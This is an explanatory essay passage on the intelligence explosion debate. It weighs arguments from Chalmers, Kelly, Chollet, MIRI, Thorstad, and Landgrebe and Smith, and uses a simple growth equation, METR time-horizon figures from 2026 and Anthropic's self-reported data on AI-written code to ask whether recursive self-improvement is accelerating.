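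Their argument applies best to a single machine that modifies itself, whereas Good described a series of machines, each designing the next. Even if each machine had a fixed design and learned at a steady rate, progress would accelerate as long as each successor learned faster. Wang and colleagues call this kind of change evolution and observe that in nature it is slow and uses many resources. It could be much faster if engineers or machines chose the changes deliberately.

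They also argue that people would still understand a steady system in principle, because a person specified how it learns. This is not very reassuring, since they acknowledge that nobody can predict what NARS will do from its design alone.

### How much depends on one exponent

A simple equation shows what the two sides disagree about:

dS/dt = 0.5 · S^p

Here dS/dt is another way of writing S′, and t is time in years. S starts at 1. The exponent p describes how strongly a system's present ability affects how fast it improves. If p is 0, present ability has no effect, and the system improves by the same amount each year. If p is 1, a system that is twice as able improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential.

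| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| p = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| p = 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| p = 1.5 | 1.8 | 4 | 16 | No finite value |

With p = 1.5, S reaches 1,600 about five weeks before the end of the fourth year, then grows without bound as the year ends. This is the only one of the four rows with a singularity in the mathematical sense. Yudkowsky's ever faster computers correspond to p = 2. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate, but we can't tell from the equation whether that happens when S is 2 or 2 million.

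After one year, all four scores are between 1.5 and 1.8, so someone with only a year of slightly inaccurate measurements could hardly tell a future singularity from steady progress.

The exponent also depends on the scale used to measure S. If p is 1, plotting the logarithm of S instead of S turns the exponential curve into a straight line. Chalmers acknowledges that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled version of that measure. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

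### Whether intelligence is one quantity

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, *WIRED* co-founder Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that it makes no sense to put intelligence on a single scale. He asks how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unimpressive at most other things. He believes every mind trades some abilities off against others, so AI will produce hundreds of new kinds of mind instead of one that is superior to ours.

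Chalmers had already answered with a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires only one ability that helps a system create systems with more of that ability. Programming could be such an ability, since a good enough programmer can write a program that programs better. A better memory for acorns, by contrast, doesn't help a squirrel produce squirrels with even better memories. If programming ability exploded, any other ability that increased along with it would explode too.

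This version leaves open which other abilities those would be. Chalmers thinks a link with scientific ability is more plausible than a link with the capacity to be happy. Kelly could accept this and still expect an explosion in programming ability to leave many human abilities unmatched. That outcome would be strange and dangerous.

Kelly also suggests that human intelligence may already be near the limit, since every other physical quantity is finite. But the limit could be far above us, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached it.

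Kelly is more persuasive when he criticizes "thinkism", his term for the belief that progress only needs more thinking. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a collider to find out how particles behave, and biologists have to wait for cells to grow. Designing minds may be similar, because researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea for a better AI works. Kelly grants that AI will speed up discovery significantly, but he objects to the idea that it could do so instantly. He considers the chance of a singularity low but "greater than zero".

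### Chollet and the brain in a jar

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the first ARC puzzles, brought culture into the debate in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of the dangers of superintelligence, answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

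Chollet complains that believers in an intelligence explosion imagine a "brain in jar" that could become ever more intelligent whatever its surroundings. He repeats this in an interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*. In his view, a person's intelligence depends on a human body, an upbringing among people and the accumulated tools of a civilisation. A brilliant person born ten thousand years ago could not have learned to read or design a computer.

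Chollet applies the extension view to self-improvement. He writes that "we are our tools", a view similar to Engelbart's. If most problem-solving ability lies in books, laboratories and institutions, a better brain improves only one part of the system. Civilisation has been improving itself for thousands of years, and Chollet expects AI to contribute to that process without greatly changing its pace.

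He also argues that no intelligence is general. A mathematical result known as the "no free lunch" theorem establishes that no method of solving problems beats chance when one averages over all possible problems. MIRI replies with an example about coins. An eighteenth-century rule, named after Laplace, estimates the chance that a coin will next land heads, after M heads and N tails, as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

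After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a probability of 5/6 that the next toss will be heads. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, the rule would be useless. But if coins have biases, the rule will learn the bias of any coin, whereas a rule that always predicts heads with a probability of 73 per cent works well only for coins with that bias. The first rule is more general in any world that has this sort of pattern, and the real world has many patterns. The theorem therefore sets no practical limit on how general an intelligence can be.

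Chollet observes that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. MIRI answers that human brains are all very similar, so we can learn little from their differences about what other minds could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that no primate ever would.

MIRI's main example is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of accumulated Go knowledge within days. MIRI sees no reason why a more general system couldn't also surpass what humans know about how to reason or do science. One reason to doubt this is that self-play needs results that a computer can check, and AI research only partly provides them.

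MIRI argues more convincingly that people don't combine their intelligence very efficiently when they have to communicate by talking or typing. In 1999 Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of opponents, who chose their moves together online with advice from strong players. A civilisation of billions may therefore be less far ahead of one very capable machine than we'd expect from its size. Even so, a machine would need access to computers and experiments, which civilisation currently owns.

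An intelligence explosion could also begin with people using tools to extend their own intelligence. Chalmers counts this "extended mind" as one route to greater-than-human intelligence, if a brain and its tools together become able to design still better tools. He expects the brain to eventually become the slowest part of such a system, so further progress would require leaving it out.

Alexey Potapov combined the two views in "Technological Singularity: What Do We Really Know?", his 2018 article for the special issue. He used the theory of metasystem transitions, in which separate systems form a larger one under a new level of control, as single cells did when they formed animals. He predicted another such transition that might be "neither purely technological, nor truly singular". Like Chollet, he considered a whole evolving system rather than an isolated brain, but he expected its complexity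 to double in less than half a year. So someone can believe that intelligence belongs to a larger system and still expect rapid growth.

### When ideas become harder to find

Chollet noticed that science has progressed at a fairly steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown enormously. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives diminishing returns as one of five reasons to doubt a singularity. The easiest improvements usually come first, so each later one takes more effort.

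One of his targets is Bostrom, who describes growth in intelligence as effort divided by "recalcitrance", meaning how strongly a system resists improvement. If a machine does all the work on itself, the effort grows in proportion to S. The exponent then depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

- If it stays constant, p is 1 and growth is exponential.
- If it falls in proportion as S rises, p is 2 and there is a singularity.
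- If it rises in proportion to S, p is 0 and growth is steady.

An online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper explains that Bostrom assumed a rapid fall in recalcitrance. He based this on past improvements in hardware and software, which seemed to double the intelligence of machines every 18 months. Thorstad replies that exponential improvements in hardware over the last fifty years have brought much slower growth in intelligence, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

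Chess illustrates both his argument and a difficulty with it. Each doubling of computing power has tended to add roughly the same number of points to a program's rating, so exponential growth in hardware has produced only steady rating gains. But the rating scale is logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. The same progress is steady in points but exponential in odds, and chess does not determine which is the right measure of intelligence.

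A singularity can also happen despite diminishing returns. Suppose that ideas become harder to find, so that a fixed staff of human researchers makes progress with p = 0.5. If AI then takes over the research, and the amount of research labour grows in proportion to S, this multiplies the right-hand side of the equation by S. p becomes 1.5, even though ideas are as hard to find as before. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a version of this argument in 2023, using standard economic models of growth.

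The result depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. If human researchers had been progressing with p = −0.5, the same change would raise p only to 0.5, and there would be no singularity. The result also depends on AI being able to replace every scarce input to research, and chips and power stations are much harder to copy than software. Thorstad can therefore accept the calculation and ask for evidence that its assumptions hold, which seems reasonable given how extraordinary the prediction is.

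### Whether anyone can model a mind

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject even the first of Chalmers's premises. In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and body, which keeps changing and never behaves in a repeatable way. Mathematics can describe such systems only partially, which is why long-range weather forecasts are unreliable. A computer can run only what someone can express mathematically, so they conclude that no computer will ever have human-level intelligence.

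In a 2024 review, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport replied that they had shown at most that current mathematics can't produce a perfect model, not that a future theory couldn't or that AI needs one. An imperfect model can still be useful, just as a map is useful even though it leaves out most details.

Chalmers points out that evolution produced intelligence without a mathematical model of anything. Engineers didn't need a theory of the human mind to train Claude either, and nobody designed its workspace. Landgrebe and Smith also devote a chapter to why machines "will not master human language", a position that was much easier to defend in August 2022 than a few months later. They could still argue that fluent conversation is not mastery, but they would then need to identify something that a merely fluent speaker cannot do.

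### The figures from 2026

Kelly wrote in 2017 that he could find no evidence of exponential growth in the performance of AI, as distinct from the resources that went into it. METR's measurements of "time horizon" now provide some. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, the figure was at least 16 hours.

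According to the January table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. If p were greater than 1, the doubling time would shrink like this and keep shrinking, whereas with p = 1 it would stay constant. But later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic were about four months, not less than three. The Institute used a stricter standard, success 80 per cent of the time, so the figures don't show that progress slowed down, but they don't show continuing acceleration either.

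The measure is also least reliable for the most capable models, which matter most to this question. METR corrected its method in March, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon also doesn't distinguish progress due to AI from progress due to people with more and more computers, so Kelly's point about resources still partly holds.

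Anthropic has published self-reported figures on the feedback loop. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, it says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code accepted into Anthropic's software in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, although people still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, so an outsider might rate the same work differently.

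Yet Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose it takes 40 per cent of the time on a project, and the rest goes on choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take 60 per cent as long as before, so it would be only about 1.7 times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from the other tasks, and OpenAI's agents often needed human help even on tasks of a few hours that they completed successfully.

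MIRI anticipated this in 2017, when it guessed that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold. That would still fit fifty years of progress into one. Such a bottleneck can also disappear suddenly. If AI learned to choose and interpret experiments as well as it writes code, the only remaining delay would be waiting for the experiments to finish.

A laboratory could estimate p more directly by giving two similar teams the same computers and the same starting model. One team would work with last year's AI assistant, and the other with an assistant twice as able on some agreed measure. The second team should improve the model about 1.4 times as fast as the first if p is 0.5, and about 2.8 times as fast if p is 1.5. If p is 1.5, each better assistant would also arrive sooner than the one before.
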